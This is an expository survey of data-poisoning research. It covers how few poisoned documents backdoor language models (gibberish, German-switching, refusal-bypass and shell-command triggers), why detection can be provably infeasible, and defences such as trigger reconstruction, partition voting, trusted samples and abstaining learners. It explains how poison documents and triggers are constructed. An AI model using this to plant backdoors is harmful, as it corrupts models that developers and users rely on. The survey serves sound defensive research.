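An attacker who controls two millionths of a training set can barely raise a classifier's average error, but can plant a backdoor in a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size tested, in models trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from web text, had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest of these models, that would be 260 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

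### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

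Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The goal was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a perplexity of 200 corresponds to choosing each token from 200 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

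The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model with the standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. These counts alone don't prove that the number of documents needed is constant. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have grown by up to a factor of 2.5 while the data grew by a factor of 43. The course of training is better evidence, because models of different sizes picked up the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

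Model size and data size mostly grew together in these runs. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which may have offset the dilution of the poisoned examples by clean data. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range of data size.

A second backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the model's pretraining with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data, and whether the backdoor worked again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each update. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, regardless of how many poisoned examples are in each.

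### Fine-tuning and later training

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data much more widely in fine-tuning, the shorter phase that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin-sounding words followed them. Increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

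In the formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly as ln ln n, where n is the size of the data set. For an 80% success rate on the German task, the formula implies that this number rises by about 17% as the data set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They warn that many formulas fit equally well over this range, so the result is a poor guide to much larger data sets. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

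Later training can weaken these backdoors or nearly remove them. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. For the German backdoor, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted may not have suitable ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives realistic safety training.

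Both pretraining backdoors are also simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model write gibberish is far from making it steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies a more practical target, models that write shell commands, and tests whether the backdoor survives later training. With one of its two poison designs, the attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 16.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 12.5% after reinforcement learning. For a 600-million-parameter model, the rates were 2.0% and 1.3%. Models trained without poison never showed the behaviour. So a backdoor from pretraining can survive later training, although the success rates were low and varied widely at the larger size.

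A backdoor's trigger doesn't have to be a string. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input activates the backdoor, and 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. This is a result for only one number of poisoned examples, so it doesn't show whether the same number would be enough with more clean data.

### Inputs that clean data do not cover

At a poisoned fraction of 0.00016%, the malicious-noise floor of η/(1 − η) is less than two errors in a million. This doesn't conflict with the experiments, because the floor concerns the average over clean inputs, and clean inputs almost never contain the trigger. Suppose that a share p of genuine documents contains it and that every poisoned document does. Among the training documents with the trigger, the poisoned share is then

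$$\frac{\eta}{\eta+(1-\eta)\,p}$$

If five genuine documents contain the trigger, 250 poisoned ones make up 98% of the documents from which the model learns what follows it. Collecting ten times as much clean data would raise the number of genuine documents with the trigger to about 50 and lower the poisoned share to 83%. But if the trigger is a random string that nobody else has ever written, the poisoned share stays at 100% however much clean data the defender adds. This may explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data.

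The two-point argument also applies to this small region. Suppose that 250 documents contain an unfamiliar header followed by random-looking characters. The header might be a genuine format for encrypted messages, in which case a good model should learn that such characters follow it, or an attacker might have invented it. The training set is the same in both cases, so in at least one of them a learner with no other information must err on at least half of the inputs that contain the header. This holds for any positive η. The average error stays tiny because the header is so rare, but that rarity doesn't protect against an attacker who can type the header.

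A learner that ignored every rare pattern would be safe from this attack, but it would also fail to learn genuine formats, names and words that appear in only a few hundred documents. A learner can keep these genuine patterns and reject the backdoor only if it has some knowledge that distinguishes them.

### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) had already proved a version of the constant-number result for classifiers. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true label, and relabels them as the other class. The learner then returns any classifier in its hypothesis class that fits the whole training set.

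For example, a spam filter might add up weights for 1,000 features of a message and let the message through if the total is positive. Ordinary mail uses only 990 of these features, so the clean data don't constrain the weights of the other ten, one of which records an odd character. The attacker adds this character to some spam and labels those messages as legitimate. The learner can fit these examples by giving the character a large positive weight. This doesn't change the filter's decisions on ordinary mail, so an accuracy test on ordinary mail wouldn't detect the backdoor.

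Manoj and Blum call this room for extra rules the memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true rule on genuine data. It cannot exceed the VC dimension d. For linear classifiers, it is at least the number of unused dimensions, here ten, so the attacker could plant ten triggers at once and choose each one's effect separately. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction will work as a trigger, so the attacker needs to know nothing about the genuine data.

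They prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when the class has a memorization capacity of at least one for the triggers available to the attacker. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of order

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the permitted failure rate on triggered inputs and δ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails. The size of the clean data set does not appear. The triggered inputs form a learning problem of their own, in which the correct answer, from the attacker's point of view, is always the target label. Once the learner has fitted enough of them, it also gives the target label to most new ones, as in ordinary learning from clean data. Clean examples don't interfere because some classifier in the class fits both groups perfectly.

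The theorem explains why clean data need not dilute a backdoor, but it doesn't explain the figure of 250. A network with billions of parameters has a VC dimension far above 250, so the formula gives a much larger number of poisoned examples than the experiments needed. Language model training also doesn't search for a classifier that fits every training example, and pretraining usually uses each document only a few times.

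If genuine data fill a convex region around the origin and the class contains only linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, any change to the boundary changes the labels of some genuine data. The memorization capacity is then zero, and no backdoor attack of this kind can succeed. A richer class can be vulnerable even when clean data cover every region. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true rule switches labels four times, and the class allows ten switches. The six spare switches let the learner relabel three isolated points, each of which has probability zero under the clean distribution.

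### Ordinary training and better-informed learners

These attacks rely on a learner that accepts any rule that fits the data. Manoj and Blum show that a learner can detect them if it knows how the attacker may alter an input. Suppose a linear boundary can stay at least γ away from every genuine example, and the learner knows that a trigger moves an input by at most γ. A poisoned example then lies within γ of a genuine input with the opposite label, but a boundary can stay γ away from both only if they are at least 2γ apart. With enough poisoned examples, the learner therefore fails to find a boundary that stays at least γ away from all the training data, which reveals the attack.

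A more general defence is adversarial training, in which the learner tries to label each training example correctly even with the permitted trigger that makes this hardest. This reduces local contamination by filling the empty region with correctly labelled, triggered copies of clean examples. If 250 examples in a million are poisoned, the correct copies outnumber them by thousands to one. Manoj and Blum prove that with enough data the learner either obtains a classifier that resists every permitted trigger or finds that no classifier fits well and rejects the training set as corrupted. In their tests on handwritten digits, the method's training loss rose with the poisoned share, and the classifiers with a low loss resisted the backdoor.

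Their proof requires that the adversarial loss have finite VC dimension and that the learner can minimize it, which may take too long in practice. The learner must also know the set of possible triggers. That is reasonable when triggers are small changes to an image, but much less so for text, where a trigger could be any phrase, writing style or length. Under the same assumptions, they show that filtering out enough of the poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists backdoors, because a method for either yields a method for the other.

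A defender can use the partition vote without knowing the triggers. If a corpus were divided among 1,000 models, 250 added documents could change at most 250 of them. As long as the other 750 continued a triggered prompt normally, the normal continuation would win the vote. Dividing a larger corpus into more parts of the same size would raise the tolerated number, as the N/n scale suggests. The constant number in Souly and colleagues' experiments is therefore a property of ordinary training and not a limit on every defence. However, each model in this defence would write much worse, because it would be trained on only 260 million of the 260 billion tokens.

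### Detection as a hypothesis test

Instead of preventing backdoors, a defender might try to detect them. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. A fair coin decides whether the N training examples come from the clean distribution P₀ or from the mixture

$$P_1=(1-\eta)\,P_0+\eta\,P_b$$

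where P_b is the distribution of the backdoored examples. The detector must say which, and its error α is the probability that it is wrong. Guessing gives α = ½. Pichler and colleagues define four types of detector, each of which knows at least as much as the one before:

| Detector | Information it receives |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model and some additional clean examples |
| Type 1 | The training set and some additional clean examples |
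| Type 2 | The training set and the exact clean distribution P₀ |
| Type 3 | The training set, P₀ and the backdoor distribution P_b |

Type 0 describes someone who downloads a finished model, and Type 1 describes a developer who can inspect the data. Any limit that holds for Type 2 also holds for Types 0 and 1, because knowing P₀ exactly is at least as good as having any number of clean examples.

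A Type 3 detector runs a standard statistical test between two known distributions. Unlike the other detectors, it is given the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, the detector only has to search the training set for it. This search misses the backdoor only when the set contains no poisoned examples, which is practically impossible when the expected number is 250.

If the backdoored data could be identical to the clean data, nobody could detect it, so Pichler and colleagues require P₀ and P_b to be at least 1 − β apart in total variation distance. Even then, if the number of possible data points is infinite, every Type 2 detector has a worst-case error of ½ over all such pairs, the same as guessing.

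### The hidden list

To prove this, Pichler and colleagues give the attacker a secret list of data points. Suppose there are a million possible points, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker makes the list by drawing 500,000 points at random, with repeats allowed, then picks each poisoned example at random from it. Since the list covers at most half of the possible points, the backdoor distribution is at least 0.5 away from the clean one, as β = 0.5 requires.

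A detector that doesn't know the list sees only points that look like fresh draws from the clean distribution. The first sign of the attack is an entry that appears more often than chance would suggest. As in the birthday problem, a repeated draw from a list of 500,000 entries becomes more likely than not after about 830 draws. If there are no repeats, the poisoned training set has exactly the same distribution as a clean one. For a list of L entries, this leads to

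$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac12\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{N^2}{L-N}\Big)$$

When the number of possible points is infinite, the attacker can make L as large as it likes, and the right-hand side approaches ½ for any fixed N. When there are K possible points, the list can have about βK entries, and solving for N gives

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta K-1)\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

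For K = 1,000,000, β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the detector needs at least 896 training examples. With a hundred times as many possible points, it would need about ten times as many examples.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of additional clean examples or the poisoned fraction η. Additional clean examples don't help a Type 2 detector, which already knows P₀. The bound omits η because the proof covers the easiest case for the detector, in which every training example comes from the list. If only 1% do, only that 1% can produce telltale repeats, and the same reasoning raises the requirement from 896 to roughly 90,000.

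Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection becomes possible with enough data when K is finite, but their guarantee requires far more examples than the lower bound. For the same million points, it requires about 34 trillion examples, even if all of them are poisoned. Better tests of whether data fit a known distribution need on the order of √K examples for fixed η and β, so the lower bound is a more realistic estimate of how much data detection needs.

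Pichler and colleagues evaluate the bound for real data sets with β = 0.001 and α = 0.1. It exceeds 10⁵ examples for a table of heart-disease records and 10⁹⁴² for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The MNIST figure counts every possible combination of pixel values as a data point, although most look like static. Restricting K to realistic images would lower it, but a hidden list of photographs would still be very hard to notice because two photographs are almost never identical pixel for pixel.

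A more serious objection is that the theorem requires the backdoor distribution to be far from the clean one, but not to do any harm. The attacker drew the list's entries from the clean distribution, so with realistic clean data they would be ordinary examples with ordinary labels, and a model trained on them would behave normally. The theorem therefore rules out a method that detects every large difference in the data, but not one that detects only the differences that plant harmful behaviour.

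Pichler and colleagues give an example of a harmful backdoor for a narrower family of detectors. Each detector projects the data onto one direction and checks whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can flip the labels of half the examples and shift their inputs so that the projection looks the same as before. In their test with 150 examples, the classifier's decision boundary moved, and the detector found nothing unusual. A detector that checked other directions might have caught this attack, but the attacker could then have adapted to it.

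### What detectors gain from assumptions

The hidden list works because the attacker can choose from an enormous number of lists, and the average over all of them looks like clean data. A detector that assumes something about the attacker has fewer possibilities to consider. Suppose it assumes the trigger is one of a million known strings, each appearing in at most one genuine document in a billion. In a corpus of 100 million documents, each string should appear in at most 0.1 documents on average. If one appears in 250, chance is not a plausible explanation, even after the detector has checked all million strings. This detector could catch a backdoor like the ones Souly and colleagues planted, if the trigger was one of those million strings.

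It would miss the backdoor in *MetaBackdoor*, because the trigger is the input's length, which leaves no unusual string to find. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must take the attacker into account or make specific assumptions about the data or the attack. They argue that much published work does neither, so its methods must fail against many untested backdoors. Almost all evaluations, they also note, test detectors only on models with backdoors and don't report false-alarm rates on clean ones, so a detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score.

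### Reconstructing the trigger rule

Once a defender has caught some triggered inputs, they still have to block others that the attacker could produce. If the trigger is a single word, the defender can filter out that word. If it is a writing style or a combination of features, the attacker can keep generating new inputs, so the defender has to reconstruct the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned labels cannot plant a rule like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker might hope to use such a rule to make reconstruction impossible.

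The proof assumes that the defender can inspect the whole model and everything it receives as input, and that the model doesn't consult an outside service. It also assumes that the training procedure is public except for the trigger rule, which affects training only through the labels (for a language model, the responses) attached to the poisoned examples. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. The defender must also have as many examples from that distribution as the attacker used, each correctly marked as a trigger or non-trigger.

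Under these assumptions, the reconstruction takes two steps:

1. Run the attacker's training procedure on the defender's own marked examples.
2. To classify a new input, give it to the resulting model and check whether the planted behaviour appears.

If the attacker's procedure reliably produces a model that recognizes 95% of triggers and reacts to 5% of other inputs, the defender's copy will too. Planting a backdoor through labels is a form of learning, and anyone with equivalent data can repeat it. For the same reason, no fast poisoning procedure can plant a rule that no fast algorithm can learn from examples, because the procedure would itself be a fast algorithm for learning the rule.

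The hidden list is an extreme example of this second case. If an attacker tried to make the model misbehave on exactly the 500,000 listed points, a model trained on 900 of them could not recognize the rest, because the attacker chose them at random. The list is therefore hidden from the model as well as from the detector.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, an input counted as a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 85–93%. In the hard version, the rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least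 512. The attackers' models and the defenders' reconstructions were then both about 50% accurate, no better than chance. The attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples (82–87% accuracy) but failed on new inputs. The easy rule also depended on a secret key, so secrecy alone did not prevent reconstruction.

Published attacks showed the same pattern. The attackers' and defenders' accuracy averaged 86% and 84% for triggers based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for statistical patterns of words. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not hinder defenders who had marked examples.

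### How far the reconstruction argument reaches

Kaneko's proof assumes the defender starts with marked triggers, and obtaining them may be the hardest part. If the trigger is a random string, a defender could read millions of ordinary conversations without ever seeing it. A defender who had a few triggered inputs could easily find the string they share, even without the theorem. Someone who has the training set and recognizes the harmful responses in it could recover the attacker's examples, but someone who only downloads the finished model could not.

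Kaneko measured how many examples a defender needs when an existing search method looks for triggers by proposing likely strings from the backdoored model itself. The backdoor required up to ten strings to appear together. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect marks. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many, and for ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the harmful response, which a defender in practice might not know.

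The result is also consistent with the impossibility of universal detection. Pichler and colleagues ask whether a data set or model contains any backdoor at all, while Kaneko asks whether a defender who already has examples of a backdoor can recover its full rule. Kaneko states that the theorem covers only reconstruction, not detection or removal.

The theorem also does not cover attackers with more control over training. Kaneko cites a 2022 construction by Goldwasser and colleagues that hides a backdoor in the random numbers used for training, so that even someone with full access to the model cannot efficiently detect it. Other constructions write a cryptographic rule directly into the model's weights. An attacker who can only add documents to a web corpus can do neither, but could tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. The proof does not cover this attack because the training inputs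 would no longer come from the distribution on which the backdoor is used. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way.

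## When most of the data is poisoned, and what extra knowledge buys

A backdoor can work with a few hundred poisoned examples, but an attacker may also supply most of the training data, for instance by opening thousands of accounts on a review site. Once the poisoned fraction η reaches one half, no learner can guarantee a useful answer from the data alone. A learner can still be useful if it is allowed to give several answers or decline to answer, or if it has more information about where the data came from.

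### The barrier at one half

Suppose a learner collects 1,000 genuine quotes to estimate the average price of a service. The quotes follow a bell curve around €200, and an attacker adds 1,000 fake ones that follow the same curve around €300. If the true average were €300, an attacker could instead add 1,000 quotes around €200. In both cases the learner sees the same even mixture of the two curves, so by the two-point argument its expected error is at least €50 in one of them. The attacker can place the fake average as far from the true one as it likes, so the error has no upper limit. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe the same symmetry, with fake data that match the genuine data except for a large shift in the mean.

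The formulas for smaller η also give one half as the limit. The distance η/(1 − η) that a Huber attacker can bridge reaches its maximum of 1 there. For a classifier under malicious noise, the lowest guaranteed error at one half is 100% if it must predict fixed labels, and 50% if it can toss coins, which is no better than guessing.

A filter cannot help, because each half of the quotes looks exactly like a genuine sample under one of the two possible truths.

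### Several answers instead of one

The learner could report both €200 and €300, and one of them would be right. More generally, the learner returns a short list of answers and succeeds if at least one is accurate. Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Santosh Vempala introduced this idea in 2008 as list-decodable learning, and Charikar and colleagues applied it to mostly poisoned data.

In general, the learner's list must contain about 1/α answers, where α = 1 − η is the clean share of the data. For example, if α is 20%, the attacker can add four more groups of quotes, each as large as the genuine group and centred on a different price. Any of the five groups could be the genuine one, so a list of four answers can miss the truth by any distance.

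The same reasoning gives an exact condition for a set of candidate truths to be indistinguishable. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, call a candidate consistent with the data if the observed density is nowhere below α times the candidate's density. To make candidates with densities p₁, …, p_L consistent all at once, the attacker must produce a density at least as high as α times the largest of them at every point. A density has a total area of 1, so this is possible exactly when

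$$\int \max_i\,p_i(x)\,dx\ \le\ \frac1\alpha$$

For two candidates, the integral is 1 plus their total variation distance, so the condition reduces to Huber's limit of η/(1 − η). For L candidates, the integral is at most L, so any 1/α candidates satisfy the condition, however far apart they are.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) show in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* that an attacker cannot force a much longer list if the learner accepts a certain error. Their argument uses a distance u large enough that, in any direction, at most a share α/20 of the clean distribution lies more than u from its mean. A point is a candidate if a share α of the data, called its supporting group, is similarly concentrated around it. With enough data, the true mean is a candidate. Two candidates at least 2u apart have supporting groups that barely overlap,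 because every record is at least u from one of them along the line that joins them. If there were 5/α such candidates, their groups would together contain more records than the whole data set. The learner can therefore pick candidates at least 2u apart until no more can be added. This gives fewer than 5/α answers, one of which lies within 2u of the true mean.

The size of u depends on the tails of the clean data. The proof gives these guarantees, with errors in standard deviations:

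| Clean share α | Answers on the list | Error, Gaussian data | Error, only the variance is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 50 | 5.6 | 28 |
| 1% | under 500 | 7.0 | 89 |
| 0.01% | under 50,000 | 9.1 | 894 |

The error grows as √ln(1/α) for Gaussian data and as 1/√α when the only assumption about the data is a bound on its variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that both rates are the best possible, up to constants, for lists of this kind.

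Their example for bounded variance needs no outliers that a filter could remove. Suppose each record contains 1,000 independent measurements, each of which is 5 with probability 2%, −5 with probability 2% and otherwise 0, which gives it a standard deviation of 1. The records in which measurement 37 equals 5 make up 2% of the data. They could be the genuine records, in which case the true mean of measurement 37 is 5 and the other means are 0. The same holds for each of the other 999 measurements, so there are 1,000 possible true mean vectors, each about 7.1 from every other. For at least half of them, every answer in a list of 500 is off by 3.5 or more. Adding measurements adds possible mean vectors, so no list whose length depends only on α is always long enough.

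For Gaussian data, a longer list does help. Chen, Compton and colleagues prove that an error of ε standard deviations requires, and in a large enough sample permits, a list of length

$$L=\exp\!\Big(\Theta\Big(\frac{\ln^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\Big)$$

where Θ stands for constant factors. The number of dimensions doesn't matter. Halving the permitted error multiplies the exponent by about four, so a list of 10 answers becomes one of about 10,000. The reason is that nearby Gaussians overlap, and the same records can support many candidates at once.

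Faster algorithms are again less accurate. The fast algorithm of Charikar and colleagues has an error of about σ/√α, where σ bounds the standard deviation, and the error is no smaller when the clean data are Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues reduce the error for Gaussian data to about α^(−1/(2r)) by studying polynomials of degree r in the data, but the running time grows with the dimension raised to a power of order r. At α = 1%, the error is about 10 for degree 1 and 3.2 for degree 2, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove a similar trade-off for statistical-query algorithms.

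### A small trusted sample

A list of answers is of limited use to a defender who has to act on one. If the defender can verify a few records by hand, they can use those records to choose an answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model and note that about ln m verified records should be enough for a list of m answers.

To see why, suppose that the clean data are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and that the true mean is on the list. For each pair of answers, the learner projects the k trusted records onto the line through both and keeps the answer closer to their average. If all the answers are at least D apart, the true mean loses to a given rival with probability at most e^(−kD²/8). The learner therefore picks the right answer with 99% probability if

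$$k\ \ge\ \frac{8}{D^2}\,\ln(100\,m)$$

For 1,000 answers that are at least 2 standard deviations apart, this means 24 trusted records. If they are at least 10 standard deviations apart, one record is enough. The price example needs only one verified quote if the two groups of quotes hardly overlap.

To estimate the mean to within ε, the learner needs a finer list and more trusted records to tell its entries apart. Chen, Compton and colleagues show that on the order of (ln L)/ε² trusted records suffice, where L is the number of entries in the list. For 10,000 measurements per record, α = 25% and ε = 0.5, this is about 31 trusted records, ignoring constants. Averaging trusted records alone, without the rest of the data, would take about 40,000. But at ε = 0.01, ln L exceeds 10,000, and averaging needs fewer trusted records than the list method.

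These savings are theoretical so far. The guarantee for their fast algorithm requires more than e^L untrusted records, or about 10⁴³ for a list of only 100 answers. They also describe the best rates for combining trusted and untrusted data as an open question.

Charikar and colleagues give a lower bound on the size of the trusted sample. Suppose some learner needs k trusted records. Someone with no trusted records could draw groups of k records from the untrusted data, run the learner as if each group were trusted, and list the answers. A group is entirely clean with probability α^k, so about (1/α)^k groups are enough to probably include a clean one. With α = 10% and k = 3, the list would have a few thousand answers. A high-accuracy list cannot be shorter than the limit for L, so when the dimension is high, the trusted sample must contain at least on the order of ln(1/α)/ε² records.

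### Batches from many users

Sometimes the defender knows which records came from the same person. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) consider phone users who each contribute k samples of what they type. A fraction η of the users are malicious and may send anything.

In the simplest case, users choose between two spellings and the learner estimates how popular one of them is. If each user makes 100 choices and the true share is near one half, the share in an honest user's batch varies by about 5 percentage points by chance. A malicious user can therefore report a share 5 points too high without standing out. If 10% of users do this, the overall average moves by 0.5 points. An attacker who instead controlled 10% of the individual choices, spread over all users, could move it by about 5 points.

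Applying Huber's η/(1 − η) to whole batches instead of single choices gives the exact limit. Batches of k choices from two populations differ by about √k times as much as single choices do, as long as the difference is small, so the attacker can hide a difference only about 1/√k as large. At η = 10%, every learner has a worst-case error of at least 5.6 points with one choice per user, 0.7 with 100, and 0.07 with 10,000.

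More choices per user do not help with honest differences between users. Let ω be the largest total variation distance between an honest user's habits and the population figure the learner wants. Qiao and Valiant prove that no learner can guarantee, even with infinitely many users, a total variation error below

$$\omega+\frac{\eta}{2\sqrt{2k}}$$

with probability greater than one half. If honest users may all differ from the target by 1 point in the same direction, the error floor stays above 1 point however much each of them types. More choices per user also don't help once half of the users are malicious. The attacker can then submit complete batches from a rival population, and the barrier at one half returns.

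Qiao and Valiant match this rate with an algorithm, but their proof requires η below 1/900 and the running time grows exponentially with the number of possible words. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives a faster method. For any fixed value of its parameter t ≥ 4, the method runs in polynomial time with an error of order ω + η^(1−1/t)√(t/k). At η = 1% and t = 4, the second term is about six times η/√k.

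### Named sources for a classifier

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, obtain a similar result for classification. Suppose that N sources each provide m examples and that a share η of the sources, less than half, is corrupt. For common classes of classifiers, their learner has an excess error of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\eta)Nm}}+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt m}$$

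up to logarithms, if the attacker cannot choose which sources to corrupt after seeing the data. With 100 sources of 10,000 examples each and 10% of them corrupt, this is about 0.2%, ignoring constants. An honest source that trained only on its own data would have an excess error of about 1%, so it gains from sharing data even though some participants are malicious.

The learner compares every pair of sources by finding the classifier whose error rates on the two differ most. It keeps a source if this difference is small for at least half of the other sources. Since most sources are honest, any source it keeps must resemble at least one honest source, so including it does little harm. The learner then trains on all the sources it kept, and it doesn't need η as an input.

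A learner that merges the sources without this comparison loses the advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that the error of any such learner can exceed η/(8(1 − η)) with probability greater than 1/20, however large the sources are. The advantage therefore depends on knowing which examples came from the same source, as well as on the restriction on the attacker.

Adding more sources of the same size can't reduce the error below a certain level. Suppose a disputed input has probability p and a fraction η of the sources are corrupt. When p is small, an honest source of m examples contains the input with probability of about mp. Each corrupt source includes one copy with the wrong label and is otherwise normal. Right and wrong labels are equally common when (1 − η)mp = η, or p = η/((1 − η)m), however many sources there are. Konstantinov and colleagues prove a lower bound of η/(8m) on every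 learner's error. Their upper bound falls only as η/√m, so the best rate remains unknown.

All of this assumes that most sources are entirely clean. If an attacker can poison 10% of the examples in every source, knowing which source an example came from doesn't help the learner decide whether to trust it, and the usual lower bounds on error apply.

### Permission to abstain

A learner that may decline to answer can give a stronger guarantee for the answers it does give. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that attach a level η to each prediction. The prediction must be correct if the true rule belongs to the class and the attacker corrupted at most a share η of the training data, even if the entire attack targeted this input. Certificates from partition votes guarantee only that the attack did not change the prediction.

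For each input, the learner finds the classifier with the fewest training mistakes among those that label the input positive, and does the same for negative. Suppose that in a sample of 10,000, the best positive classifier makes 50 mistakes and the best negative one makes 400. If the correct label were negative, the attacker would have had to corrupt at least 400 examples. So the learner can answer "positive" and guarantee that this is correct as long as no more than 399 examples (3.99%) are corrupted. If both classifiers make the same number of mistakes, the learner abstains.

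Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this guarantee can cover more inputs than theirs. At level η, their learner is guaranteed to answer on exactly those inputs where the true rule agrees with every classifier that differs from it on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample. If one of these classifiers disagrees with the true rule about an input, the relabelling attack from nasty noise can make the data fit both rules equally well, so any guarantee on that input would fail under one of them. At η = 50%, every classifier in the class falls within this range, so the learner is guaranteed to answer only where the whole class agrees.

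How often the learner must abstain depends on the data. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over a ball and a large sample, it must abstain on at most about 2π√d·η of inputs, where η is the fraction of training data that is poisoned. With d = 9 and 1% poisoning, the learner can answer for over 80% of inputs. With d = 1,000 and the same poisoning, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

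An attacker can still force the learner to abstain on a chosen input, which may do enough harm if the input is an urgent payment. The guarantee also fails if no classifier in the class is perfect. Balcan and colleagues can then guarantee only that an attacker can't cause a mistake unless every low-error classifier in the class would make it too.

### When the clean data may change

So far, the learner has been helped by extra knowledge or an easier task. A defender who can't assume that clean data stay the same over time knows less, and an attacker may then need far less than half of the data. Suppose a fraud detector receives a batch of examples every day for 1,000 days, and the last 100 batches follow a new rule. If the true rule never changes, the first 900 batches show that the new ones are false. If it can change, fraudsters may have adopted new methods, or an attacker may have written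 the last 100 batches. The data are the same in both cases, so no learner can know which rule to use tomorrow, even though the attacker would control only 10% of the data.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies models that learn from a sequence of tasks and cannot revisit earlier data. It analyses regularization-based methods, which fit each new task while penalizing movement away from the previous model. A strong penalty limits the effect of poisoned tasks but also prevents the model from following genuine change.

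Hu and Duan's impossibility theorem concerns an attacker who poisons a fixed share of the tasks. If the attacker shifts the data in one direction, then for some problems no regularization-based method can guarantee that its excess error tends to zero. The same is true if the attacker uses zero-mean noise whose permitted strength grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. Hu and Duan's explanation for the shifted data is that poisoning becomes statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change.

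The theorem doesn't cover methods that store old examples, which Hu and Duan test only in experiments. They also prove it for clean tasks that all follow the same distribution, a setting where storing a summary of each task can help. Suppose each task provides an average with a standard error of 0.1, and an attacker raises 10% of these averages by 1. A running average ends up 0.1 too high. A learner that stored every task's average could take their median, which would be off by only about 0.014 after many tasks. The remaining error shrinks as the individual tasks get larger.

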